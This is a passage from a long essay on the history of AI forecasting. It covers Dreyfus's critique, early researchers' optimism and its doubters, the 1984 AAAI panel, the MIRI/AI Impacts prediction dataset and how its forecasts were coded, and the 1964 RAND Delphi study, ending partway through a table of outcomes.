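Later writers disagree about how good this critique was. McCorduck's history gave Muehlhauser the impression that Dreyfus argued badly, knew little about AI and deserved to be ignored. Minsky's colleague Papert took that view in a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He accused Dreyfus of concluding that no algorithm could exist because Dreyfus himself could not imagine one. He called Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess "nothing but muddle". Papert also mentions being told that defending Simon was pointless, since other people really had made false claims about AI's achievements.

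Crevier thought that some of Dreyfus's comments had proved accurate and perceptive, and that researchers might have acted on them sooner if he had been less aggressive. Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading the 1965 report he judged it largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. He adds that few AI researchers answered it, and that those who did often misstated its arguments. Armstrong and colleagues also rate the report highly, especially its prediction that computers would have trouble with ambiguity, but they think Dreyfus pushed his conclusions too far.

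He was right that the programs of 1965 were not a few steps away from general intelligence. He also said that digital computers could never handle the flexible, unstructured tasks of ordinary life, and that researchers could do "nothing directly" towards building intelligent machines until they had a different kind of computer. But language models running on digital computers now routinely handle ambiguous sentences.

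Muehlhauser defends Dreyfus by pointing out that he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one running the hand-written symbolic programs of the time. This explains some passages, but it is harder to apply to his statement that machines with the necessary flexibility "could not be digital computers", so Papert's complaint seems fair there. Dreyfus judged the next ten or twenty years well, but he judged poorly what was possible at all.

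### Historians, textbooks and anthologies

McCorduck and Crevier wrote histories for general readers and drew on interviews with participants. Interviews can preserve changes of mood that technical papers leave out. Danny Hillis remembered that the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was in "explosive growth" when he visited as a freshman in 1974. When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, and the simple demonstrations had "turned out to be just that". But Hillis described his earlier hopes when he already knew what had come of them.

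Nilsson wrote as an insider, and so did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose textbook introduces many students to the field. They call their section on 1952 to 1969 "Early enthusiasm, great expectations" and their section on 1966 to 1973 "A dose of reality". This is a sensible way to teach how difficult AI is, but it means students already know the early forecasts failed when they first read them, and see them as examples of overconfidence.

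General anthologies of expert error, such as Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky's *The Experts Speak* (1984), collect only quotations that turned out to be wrong, so they leave out researchers who correctly doubted that AI would come quickly.

### What repetition removed

Dreyfus documented how a modest claim about chess became stronger as others repeated it. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon described a chess program that was "not yet fully debugged". They warned that they could not say much about its behavior, though they thought it played the opening well. In 1959 the mathematician Norbert Wiener told a philosophy conference that chess machines could answer the moves of a master game with the textbook replies until some point in the middle game. At the same conference the philosopher Michael Scriven said machines were "already capable of a good game". In October 1960 the program lost in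 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner.

The warning about bugs had disappeared, and "good in the opening" had become a good game. Dreyfus believed that Wiener was relying on the claim by Newell, Shaw and Simon, which is plausible, but Dreyfus did not prove it. The sequence still shows that forecasters in 1960 could easily have overestimated existing machines, and anyone who thinks machines already play well will naturally expect a champion soon.

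The *Life* quotation lost its context in a similar way. Darrach wrote that many computer scientists considered talk of independent machines "cybernetic hoopla", though he added that most of them were hardware engineers. Crevier repeated only the sentence about a machine of average human intelligence within three to eight years, but he did report Minsky's denial. Armstrong and colleagues' opening paragraph cites the article as an example of the claim that AI was "just around the corner" but does not mention the dispute. The article itself includes the sceptics' view but not Minsky's denial, which he made after it came out.

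Writers quoted Simon's "within twenty years" prediction without the surrounding paragraph on comparative advantage and cited it from his 1965 book, which made it a stronger claim with a later deadline.

### Why the founders expected quick success

In 1982 a *Fortune* journalist wrote that AI researchers had repeatedly fallen for a "first-step fallacy" by assuming that a simple system that worked would lead to a practical, intelligent machine. Dreyfus had made the same point about two researchers who defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal, writing that by their definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon.

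Good evidence from the time supports this explanation. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1958 that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would give a computer the extra power to prove an important theorem and compose significant music. Bar-Hillel saw the same mistake in machine translation. Researchers had solved many problems in the first year or so and thought a working system was close, but those were the simplest problems, and the "very hard" ones remained.

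But a feeble first system sometimes does lead to success. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos could beat a weak player at chess on a six-by-six board, and 41 years later a machine beat Kasparov. Nobody could have been certain in 1956 whether chess programs would ever get that far. The fallacy explains why researchers thought their approach would work, but not why they expected it to take ten or twenty years.

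Another explanation is the belief that chess held the core of human thought. Edward Feigenbaum and McCorduck recorded this belief in a 1983 history, many years after the forecasts, but Dreyfus quotes a source closer to the time. In it, Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that they had devised their theorem program to learn how it is possible to prove theorems, discover scientific laws, play chess or understand English prose. They evidently expected one kind of explanation to cover all four.

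A belief in the importance of chess may have shortened Simon's forecasts, but it can't explain the optimism of the whole group. In 1962, Good thought the main problem was matching the abilities of a small lizard, which was "totally unable to play draughts". He saw the difficulty in abilities unrelated to board games, yet he still expected an explosion in science by 1978.

Early researchers could not program a machine to think like a person without knowing how people think. The historian H. P. Newquist suggests that most of them believed they would overcome that problem "within a matter of years". Simon's writing supports this, since he claimed in 1961 that processes such as intuition and judgment were beginning to lose their mystery. The following year Newell listed the difficulties in organising their problem-solving programs and admitted that most were not fully solved.

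Armstrong and colleagues add a reason the mistake was easy to make. By 1955 computers could already do calculations that only highly skilled people could do, so it was natural to expect that they would soon manage things any child can do, such as understanding a sentence. Researchers later learned that the order is often the reverse, which is known as Moravec's paradox. Reasoning that people find hard can take little computation, while seeing and moving take an enormous amount. This explains the Dartmouth list of aims well, but it explains Good's mistake less well, because he had already guessed that the lizard was the hard part and still underestimated how hard it would be.

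Money may also have played a part. Patrick Winston of MIT said in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". If so, some forecasts overstated what their authors believed. But Winston named no examples, and Good's guesses do not seem to have been written to win funding.

### The doubters

Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, did not expect human-level AI soon, although all these explanations assume that the field as a whole was optimistic. At a panel discussion in 1961 he granted that a computer could in principle imitate a brain, but only if someone first described the brain exactly, which nobody could do. He thought that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, in which many components together performed a function that none performed alone. Such a computer might be "very difficult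 for humans to invent".

In 1963 Shannon expected remarkable advances over the next ten or twenty years in programs that used rules of thumb, but nothing spectacular in that time from attempts to simulate nerve cells. He thought machines becoming smarter than people and taking over was "a long way in the future", if it ever happened. His forecast about simulating nerve cells held up for those twenty years, and the approach later led to deep learning. Critics rarely quote him, perhaps because his forecast about machines taking over gave no date and was not wrong.

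Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, spoke on the same 1961 panel. He began by saying he was no expert on computers, then described the limits of existing programs. McCarthy replied that Pierce's general picture was "almost completely false" because he was judging by existing computers and by practices that were already becoming obsolete. Pierce said he was "not at all converted" and answered McCarthy point by point. When Minsky offered his bets, Pierce said people enjoy talking about futures that nobody can prove will not happen. He said he did not know what would happen.

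In a 1960 paper on cooperation between people and computers, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines alone to do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He allowed five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it before machines could manage without people, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". That range is almost as wide as McCarthy's "five to 500 years", and Licklider published it 17 years earlier.

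Some researchers had narrower doubts. Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first mechanical dictionary for translation, wrote in 1963 that the outlook was "grim" for anyone still hoping for fully automatic, high-quality translation. Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser suspected that achievements in problem solving would remain "isolated technical triumphs" until programs could perceive patterns.

Some of the doubters had poor reasons. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal systems ruled out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser objects that Taube never explains why the theorem would stop a machine but not a brain. A careful reader in 1961 would have had to work out which sceptics to believe, as well as which optimists.

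Nobody knows how common these doubts were. Most early AI publications contain nothing about how fast the field would progress, and Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason than optimists to write about the pace.

### Checking the histories against the originals

Muehlhauser's review checked the familiar story against the original sources. He read or skimmed several histories, looked up many of the predictions they mention, and asked what he would have believed at the time. He found that the early optimism was real. Simon's 1957 talk, Good's series of dates and Minsky's 1967 book all support this. But he thinks people commonly exaggerate other examples, and the two he examines most closely, Simon's "within twenty years" and the *Life* article, are among the most often quoted.

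Removing those two from the list would therefore weaken it less than their fame suggests, because Minsky's signed forecast of 1967 and Good's dates would remain, and they also failed. The list would no longer give the impression that leading researchers publicly promised human-level machines by 1978 or an end to human work by 1980.

Muehlhauser also guesses how he would have fared as a forecaster. With fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to people like Simon and Minsky, he might well have shared their hopes. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus. He admits that he made these guesses knowing the outcome, and he calls his investigation incomplete and unsystematic. Armstrong and colleagues are less confident that careful study would have helped. They argue that in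 1965 an outsider had good reason to trust the experts over Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing.

### The 1984 panel

By the 1980s researchers were using the failures to warn each other. Expert systems were making money, but Winston feared that "romantic expectations" would again end in great disappointment. In 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a panel on this danger at its annual meeting. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the published transcript.

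Drew McDermott of Yale, who chaired the panel discussion, described a worst case for the next five years. The Strategic Computing Initiative, an American military programme, would collapse because its self-driving vehicles didn't work. Japan's "fifth generation" project to build intelligent computers would go nowhere. Every start-up would fail, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects to avoid mentioning AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter".

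McDermott then said that he did not think this, or even a milder version of it, was "very likely to happen". Later accounts tend to omit that sentence. Even Muehlhauser, who is careful about other people's quotations, replaces it with an ellipsis. An archived Wikipedia article, *AI winter*, credits the warning at the meeting to Minsky and Roger Schank, another Yale researcher. Schank was on the panel but Minsky was not, though he may have spoken elsewhere at the meeting.

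Schank described a failed forecast of his own. Ten years earlier, his colleague Eugene Charniak had told him that he was promising too much, and Schank had replied that he could do all the things he had promised in ten years. "I haven't done them," he told the audience, and he now doubted that even fifty years would be enough. He feared that large companies would set up AI groups with poorly trained staff, get little from them and complain to senior people at the Defense Department.

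John McDermott, who had developed R1, was not convinced that disappointed customers would stop paying. He thought they would learn what the technology could do. Ron Ohlander represented DARPA, the Pentagon agency that paid for much AI research. An audience member reminded him that the agency had cut back its work on speech understanding in the 1970s after people came to see the work as a failure. Ohlander put the chances of that happening again at "nil".

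These forecasts had short deadlines, and some were wrong. The market for Lisp machines, computers built specially for AI programs, collapsed in 1987. The Strategic Computing Initiative cancelled new spending on AI in 1988, and the Japanese project quietly dropped its original goals in the 1990s. A milder version of the AI winter arrived within five years. Remembering the 1960s had made the panelists cautious about what machines could do, but some of them were still wrong about their own funding.

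The effect on forecasts of human-level AI was clearer. Muehlhauser concludes that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, and that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow commercial programs. The collection of forecasts he consulted contains only three individual predictions from 1971 to 1992, all based on comparing trends in computer power with estimates of the brain's. Researchers who gave no date could not get it wrong, so the scarcity of predictions in this period is not evidence that they had become better forecasters.

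At the 1984 panel, a man from a large company said his group was already dropping the terms "AI" and "expert systems" to keep expectations down. Managing expectations was still a problem for AAAI a decade later. Grosz (2005) recalls in *Whither AI* that AAAI's main challenge in 1993–95 was to agree on a path for the field that "realistically predicted" what AI could contribute over the next ten years.

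## Turning statements into dates, and the patterns that result

Predictions such as Minsky's and Good's must be converted into dates before they can be averaged or plotted on a graph. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI made since 1950, and they found 257. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) converted the usable ones into dates and concluded that forecasters tend to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. They also concluded that experts' forecasts look the same as everybody else's, but this finding depended on a misread column in a spreadsheet.

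### From 257 predictions to 65

Armstrong and Sotala defined a prediction as any statement that narrows what a reader should expect of the future. This includes conditional forecasts (if somebody builds an AI that is cheap to copy and run, many people will lose their jobs), plans for building a machine, and arguments that AI is impossible. Only 95 of the 257 predictions gave a time for the arrival of a machine with roughly human mental abilities. Arguments that AI is impossible are not among the 95 because they give no arrival time.

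Some forecasters made several of those 95 timeline forecasts. A few entries were the results of whole surveys, so the answers of dozens of people could count only as much as one journalist's remark.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies when human-level AI might arrive, edited the collection and published its own version in 2015. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* lists the changes. The editors removed survey results, duplicates, and statements the same person made less than ten years apart. They also removed entries that did not seem to be about general AI and some that appeared to have been collected in a biased way. They added a few forecasts that Wang and Potter had missed. Even with these additions, the edited version has 65 entries, so the editors must have removed more than 30 of the original 95.

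Editing could not correct every error, because the collectors often worked from second-hand accounts of forecasts, which Muehlhauser found frequently differ from the originals. For example, another catalogue, AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, gives Good's 1970 forecast as 1993 give or take a decade, but Good wrote "c. 1994 ± 10". That error is only one year, but the misdating of Simon's "within twenty years" moved his deadline by five.

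### One statement, several dates

Few forecasters had named a year by which they gave AI a 50% chance. Armstrong therefore read the statements, or extracts from them, and reduced each to a single year, which he called the "median" estimate. He took the midpoint of a range, rounded down. If a forecaster gave a year with a 50% probability, Armstrong used that year, and for a survey he used the median expert's date. Some people had forecast only a partial AI, or only a machine far beyond human ability. Armstrong left their dates unchanged because there were not many forecasts of either kind, and the numbers of each were roughly equal.

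Other phrases required judgment. "Within thirty years", written in 1970, could mean any time from 1970 to 2000, which has a midpoint of 1985, or it could mean 2000 itself.

The date assigned to a forecast can depend on how its midpoint is calculated. Good's 1959 forecast of "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" gives a range of 13.3 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989. The arithmetic midpoint is 21.7 years, which Armstrong's rule turns into 1980. But Good expressed his range as a ratio, so the geometric mean is the more natural centre. The square root of 13.3 × 30 is 20 years, Good's own central figure, which gives 1979.

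The geometric mean and the arithmetic midpoint differ by less than two years for Good's range, but the gap grows quickly as the range widens. For McCarthy's "five to 500 years", the geometric mean gives 2027, while the arithmetic midpoint of 252.5 years gives 2229.

AI Impacts used a different rule and recorded up to two years for each statement: the earliest year by which, according to the forecaster, AI is more likely than not to have arrived, and the latest year by which it is less likely than not to have arrived. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the second year, 2080. The rule can therefore record a prediction that AI will not arrive by some date, called a reverse prediction, without treating that date as the year the speaker expected AI.

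The editors wanted to avoid an oddity in Armstrong's method. Someone who expects AI "in about 100 years" probably means much the same as someone who expects it "within about 100 years", but taking midpoints can put their forecasts 50 years apart. But the two-year rule can also mislead, because it records a person who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 as calling it likely from 3000, although she may expect it by 2050. The earliest likely year can therefore be much later than the date at which the forecaster would give AI an even chance, and the latest unlikely year can be much earlier.

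If a reader takes Good's forecast to mean "about 20 years", the AI Impacts rule gives 1979 for both dates. A reader who treats the end of his range as a deadline would instead record 1989 as the earliest likely year.

Coding Good's prediction as a single year leaves out his condition that somebody would build the machine within a century. Suppose again that he gave this a 60% chance, and that he left a 10% chance on either side of his range. The overall chance of the machine is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, by 1979 and 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, by 1989. On these figures, the chance passes 50% in the later 1980s, several years after the 1979 or 1980 that a coder would probably enter.

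Such choices matter less for the dataset as a whole than they do for one forecast:

| Version and rule | Mean date | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Original 95, Armstrong's single year | 2040 | 2030 |
| Edited version, Armstrong's single year | 2046 | 2030 |
| Edited version, earliest likely year | 2067 | 2037 |
| Edited version, latest unlikely year | 2067 | 2033 |

Removing about a third of the entries left the median at 2030, and changing the rule moved it by three to seven years. The mean is much less stable because a few forecasters named very distant dates, and AI Impacts describes its own means as "fairly meaningless". If one of 65 people says 3000 instead of 2040, the mean rises by nearly 15 years, while the median may not move.

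### Always twenty years away

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala tested this by counting the years between each forecast and the date it gave. Of the 62 forecasts they labelled "expert", 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 (39%) of the 33 they labelled "non-expert".

One cynical explanation for twenty-year forecasts is that forecasters get credit for working on something important, and nobody can prove them wrong during their current careers. This fits older researchers better than young ones, since a 35-year-old who says "twenty years" will be 55 by then and probably still working. An honest forecaster who thinks the problem is hard but solvable might also say twenty years, so we can't infer a forecaster's motive from the date alone.

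Armstrong and Sotala call the pattern "weak evidence" of a preference for dates 16 to 25 years away, and almost two-thirds of the forecasts fall outside that range. People also like round numbers, and the range includes everyone who says 20 or 25.

Armstrong's coding may have added to the effect. If he read "within forty years" as a range starting immediately and used its midpoint, he would have dated the prediction 20 years away, and "within fifty years" would have become 25. Forecasts with distant deadlines could then fall in the popular window even though the forecasters never mentioned twenty years. Nobody has reported how many entries this affects.

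### Just in time for the forecaster

According to a rival theory, people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, named this the Maes-Garreau law after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. The forecasters' supposed motive is the hope that a superhuman machine might save them from dying. Critics call such a rescue the "Rapture of the Nerds".

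Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 forecasts. The predicted year for AI was within five years of the forecaster's expected death, before or after, in only 12 of them (22%). They concluded that the data did not support the law.

The conclusion is probably right, but the count alone does not establish it, because Armstrong and Sotala did not work out how many of the 55 gaps would fall within five years by chance. A 60-year-old who expects to live to 80 and thinks, for reasons unrelated to death, that AI is twenty years away would match the law perfectly. If the gaps were spread evenly over a century, only five or six would fall in that ten-year window, so 12 is not obviously a small number.

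AI Impacts ran a better test on its edited version. If people predicted that AI would arrive near the end of their lives, older forecasters would give much shorter horizons. A 30-year-old who expected to live to 80 would say 50 years, and a 70-year-old would say 10. The correlation between age and horizon would then be close to −1, a perfect inverse relationship. The actual correlation was −0.017, almost zero. A few very distant dates could hide a weak relationship, but they could hardly hide one close to −1.

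A looser version of the idea, that forecasters expect to live to see AI, is harder to test because anyone under about 60 who predicts AI within twenty years fits it, whether or not the thought of death influenced the forecast.

### The expert column

Armstrong and Sotala's most damaging claim was that there seems to be "no such thing as an 'AI expert'" for timeline forecasts. When they graphed the horizons of experts and non-experts, the two groups looked almost identical, which they took as a strong hint that both reach their dates by similar mental shortcuts. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the claim in their 2014 paper, adding that, excluding dates after 2100, the experts' forecasts had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 26 years and the non-experts' 27.

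Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reported that the published spreadsheet had no column separating experts from non-experts. Eight columns recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date, for example by a causal model or a philosophical argument, and one of these was labelled "expert authority". That label applied to 62 of the 95 entries, the same number that the 2012 paper had counted as experts. Sotala agreed that somebody must have mistaken this column for a list of experts, and both he and Armstrong accepted the correction.

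The label seems to have covered forecasts in which an expert gave an opinion without further reasons, and forecasts in which a non-expert relied on what experts had said. An AI researcher who supported a date with a model or an argument was therefore counted as a "non-expert".

Grace notes that Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel, who both work on AI, were not labeled experts. Darrach was, presumably because his *Life* article reported the opinions of researchers. Moravec, Good and three others were in both groups, once for a forecast based on their own authority and once for one based on something else. Grace points out that similar results are less surprising when the experts and non-experts are "literally the same people". But these repeated names made up only a little over 10% of the entries, and she thought about ten entries were obviously in the wrong group. The label was related to expertise,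 but not closely enough to support a claim about it.

The test would have been weak even with correct labels. The shares in the 16-to-25-year window were 34% and 39%, and with groups of 62 and 33, a difference of up to about 20 percentage points could easily arise by chance. The test could therefore have missed a fairly large difference between experts and laypeople.

Armstrong then repeated the count using AI Impacts' edited data and its grouping of forecasters by occupation. The grouping separates people who work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), another name for a machine with broad human ability, from other AI researchers and from "futurists", who write about the long-term future of technology. Armstrong measured the horizon from the earliest likely year.

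| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups no longer look alike. Half of the people outside these fields put AI more than 75 years away, compared with only one AGI researcher. But the percentages are based on very few people. The edited version includes 13 AGI researchers, so 54% is seven people, and the 13% for "others" is one person. The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers could still be due to chance.

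Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still had a clear tendency to choose 10 to 25 years. The tendency is weaker than the table suggests, because this window is fifteen years wide and the 2012 window was only ten. In the original data, 34 of 95 forecasts, or 36%, fell in the ten-year window. After the editing and the new coding, the fifteen-year window contained the same share.

The correction removes the evidence that experts forecast like laypeople, but it doesn't show that experts forecast well, since a group can differ from laypeople and still be wrong. Among forecasts made since 2000, the median earliest likely year was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, and it is unclear which group to trust. AGI researchers may know more about the subject, or people who expect human-level AI soon may be more inclined to work on it.

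### Old forecasts and recent ones

In the same dataset, AI Impacts found a correlation of 0.13 between the date of a forecast and its horizon, so later forecasters tended to name very slightly longer horizons. If forecasters in every decade had named the same year, say 2030, their horizons would have shrunk from 70 years in 1960 to 20 years in 2010, and the correlation would have been −1. If they had always predicted AI the same number of years ahead, there would have been no correlation.

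This is weak support for the joke about twenty years, because most of the forecasts were made within twenty years of each other and so are a poor guide to long-run change. AI Impacts also split the forecasts at the year 2000. The share of people who expected AI within any given number of years was similar in the two groups. The largest difference was about 15 percentage points, which is fairly likely to occur by chance.

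AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* suggests that people who keep predicting AI in the same number of years may not be using information about the world at all, since the world has changed since the first forecasts. But a consistent forecaster can also produce a date that keeps moving. Suppose she thinks that AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any year in which it has not yet arrived. The chance that it does not arrive within 23 years is 0.97 to the power 23, or about 50%, so in 1960 she would give 1983 as her median date. If AI had not arrived by 1983 and she still believed in 3% a year, she would give 2006.

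Her reasoning is consistent, so a moving date does not prove that a forecaster was careless or dishonest. But it does mean that nothing she learned in those 23 years changed her estimate, which would be odd for someone who worked in the field and saw machine translation and general problem solving prove much harder than people expected.

The forecasts are generally similar, except for those made before 1980. All six of these in the edited dataset have horizons below the overall median of 30 years. If early and late forecasters had thought alike, each early forecast would have had an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would have been (½)⁶, or about 1.6%.

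That figure overstates the evidence that the pioneers were unusually optimistic, because the calculation treats the six forecasts as independent draws from the range of opinion at the time. They were not independent, since the founders knew each other and discussed each other's work. Minsky said in 1961 that Simon and his colleagues shared his optimism. If the six forecasts amount to only three separate opinions, the chance rises to 1 in 8.

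The six predictions are also only those that someone published and a collector later found. Shannon expressed doubts but gave no year that a coder could record. A sample that could include Simon and Minsky but not Shannon would lean towards short horizons even if most researchers in 1961 were cautious. Splitting the data at 1980 may have added to the effect. AI Impacts says it chose the year 2000 without looking for a pattern in the data, but it doesn't say the same about 1980. Someone who tries several dividing years is likely to find one that makes a small group look unusual.

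The founders' own writings are better evidence of their optimism than this calculation. The six entries cannot show what the typical researcher of the 1960s believed, and computer scientists surveyed in 1972 gave later dates.

### Four circles of forecasters

The later forecasts have a similar weakness. Muehlhauser sorted the edited dataset by forecaster and found that three groups supplied about 70% of it. He put 5 forecasts from before 1971 in a group for the earliest AI scientists. Another 18 came from a close circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s. Most of them met on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4, where members discussed future technology and the possibility of superhuman machines. Alexander Kruel, a writer interested in the same subjects, collected the next 23 through interviews in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser put the remaining 29 under "other".

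These numbers add up to 75, although he says he is sorting 65 forecasts. The error is most likely in the last figure. The first three groups contain 46 forecasts, which is 71% of 65 and matches his "about 70%", but only 61% of 75. If the total is 65, "other" should be 19. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a later copy of the same article, still gives 29.

With the corrected total, the 1990s futurists and Kruel's interviews supply 41 of the 65 forecasts, or 63%. Kruel interviewed a varied group, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers, Nilsson, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. But he asked them all more or less the same questions within about two years. His interviews are therefore more like a survey than a record of what people chose to announce, even though AI Impacts had removed survey results from the dataset.

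The people who searched for forecasts were close to both groups. MIRI had created LessWrong, the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of MIRI's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was an active member of Extropy Chat. Muehlhauser suspects that many forecasts entered the dataset because they were easy for these searchers to find. Searchers who knew the machine-learning community might have found different ones. He had also read several suitable forecasts that were missing from the dataset.

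Comparing forecasts made before and after 2000 partly means comparing a few social circles. The 1990s futurists argued with each other for years, and some of them used the same estimates of the brain's computing power. Eighteen such forecasts provide less information than eighteen made independently. Muehlhauser advises against drawing strong conclusions from any pattern in the dataset.

### Forecasting without feedback

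Armstrong and Sotala also had a reason, independent of the spreadsheet, to expect bad forecasts. Psychologists, among them James Shanteau, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, had found that how well experts perform depends heavily on the type of task. Experts tend to judge well when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly, can break it into parts, and quickly find out whether they were right. They do badly with unique problems whose outcomes arrive late or never.

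A weather forecaster has most of these advantages, and one whose probabilities are too high can see the mistake within weeks and lower them. A researcher who predicted in 1967 that human-level AI would arrive "within a generation" had to wait at least twenty years for one result. By then the methods and the computers had changed, so even that result taught little about how to make the next forecast. Armstrong and Sotala found only one feature on Shanteau's list that clearly favoured AI forecasters, which was that people expect them to make some errors.

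Experts can improve their chances of being right by splitting the question into smaller ones, building a model and fitting it to known data, or making short-range forecasts and checking how those turn out. In some fields a simple formula based on the experts' own criteria does better than the experts. Armstrong and Sotala found that a surprising number of forecasters had done none of this and had only reported a feeling. Their examples are Good's 1962 guess and a paper by Armstrong himself.

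A model helps only if it covers the difficult part of the problem. Many forecasters started from Moore's law, which says that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. They estimated the computing power of the brain, worked out when computers would match it and predicted AI for that year. Armstrong and Sotala call this a forecast of "grind", meaning progress that reliably follows from money and hard work. Managers can often estimate grind well, at least for projects they are not running themselves. But AI might also need new ideas, as McCarthy's joke about Einsteins implied, and these are harder to forecast. Mathematicians rarely predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from the nineteenth century, although they know precisely what a proof must establish. AI forecasters did not know which ideas were missing. Armstrong and Sotala complain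 that forecasters who relied on computing power often never showed that AI could be built without new ideas.

They also point out that expert forecasts made at similar times often differed by fifty years. If people with the same training reach such different conclusions, they argue, the training can't be what led any of them to the right answer. This argument has some force, but reducing every forecast to one year exaggerates the disagreement. One person may name 2030 and another 2080 while each thinks the other's date quite possible. Good gave a range in 1959 and again in 1970, and a graph of single years shows neither range.

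The argument about feedback is sounder, and the 2016 correction does not affect it because its evidence comes from other professions. It does not support the idea that laypeople forecast AI as well as researchers do, since laypeople get no feedback either and know less about the subject. It also does not establish whether forecasts are too early or too late, because lack of feedback can leave a pessimist as badly calibrated as an optimist. It is therefore no reason to simply add twenty years to every forecast. Armstrong and Sotala recommend treating any predicted date as much more uncertain, allowing for an earlier arrival as well as a later one.

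## What surveys and Delphi studies of 1964 to 1973 predicted

Three early studies avoid part of the MIRI dataset's selection problem because their organisers put the same questions to a whole group and reported the cautious answers along with the bold ones. The RAND Corporation published the first in 1964. A poll of computer scientists followed in 1972, and four researchers in California published the third in 1973.

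### How the RAND panels worked

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 worked at RAND, 7 were its consultants and 40 came from elsewhere. The study had six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and on average 14 or 15 people replied to each.

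RAND used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Its designers hoped to let experts exchange reasons with less of the social pressure of a meeting, where people may defer to a persuasive speaker, cling to an opinion they have stated in public, or follow the majority.

In the first round, members of the science panel named inventions they thought the world urgently needed and could have within 50 years. The organisers reduced the suggestions to 49 items. In the second round, each member estimated how likely each invention was to arrive in each of a series of periods, and the organisers worked out the year by which that member gave it a 50% chance of arriving. They reported the median and quartiles of these years; the quartiles mark off the middle half of the answers. In the last two rounds, members who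 disagreed with the majority gave their reasons, and the organisers passed some of these on to the others.

Answers could change a lot within a few months. The science panel's median date for the widespread use of drugs that change personality was 2050 in the second round, 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth. The organisers had reworded the item and some members had joined or left, so nobody can tell how much of this 67-year shift came from better arguments.

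### What the automation panel expected

The automation panel dated 25 developments. Gordon and Helmer state exact medians for only a few of them, but their chart lists the developments in order of median date. Tracking all aircraft came second, with a median of 1974, and automatic decision-making by managers came twelfth, with 1979. The nine developments between them, including grammatical machine translation and automatic libraries, must therefore have had medians from 1974 to 1979.

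The machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests ranked eighteenth, with a median date of 1995 in the third round and 1990 in the fourth. Next was a universal language that would evolve from automated communication, which the panel expected by 2000. The median date for a direct link between brain and computer that would extend a person's intelligence was 2010, but the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2600.

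Human-level AI was not among the 25. The closest item went to the science panel, which considered whether computers would become the most significant source of intelligence on Earth. The consensus was that this would not happen within 50 years, if ever. This reverse prediction was right, because computers did not hold that position in 2013. But the organisers left the item out of their final chart of 31 scientific breakthroughs, so anyone collecting predictions from the chart would miss it.

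Nearly everyone on the automation panel thought unemployment caused by machines would be a very serious problem. A third expected social upheavals, but most thought governments and others could prevent severe disruption. The panel rated new kinds of employment and retraining highest among ten remedies, and laws to protect household and service jobs from automation lowest.

### Ten forecasts and their outcomes

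The table compares ten of the automation panel's 25 items with what happened. These ten are the items whose outcomes are easiest to check, not a random sample. Unless an item mentions widespread use, the first regular service counts as success.

| Item | Median forecast | Outcome and judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, predictive tracking of all aircraft | 1974 | American control centres tracked airliners by computer by the mid-1970s, but many small aircraft still fly where nobody tracks them. "All" may have meant all aircraft under control. | Undecidable |
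| Direct links from shops to banks | 1974–79 | A Nebraska savings institution put terminals in supermarkets in 1974, and card terminals spread from 1979. | On time |
| Office automation displaces a quarter of the workforce | 1974–79 | American employment rose from about 69 million in 1964 to about 99 million in 1979. "Displaces" here means that people lose their work, not that their duties change. | Forecast too early |
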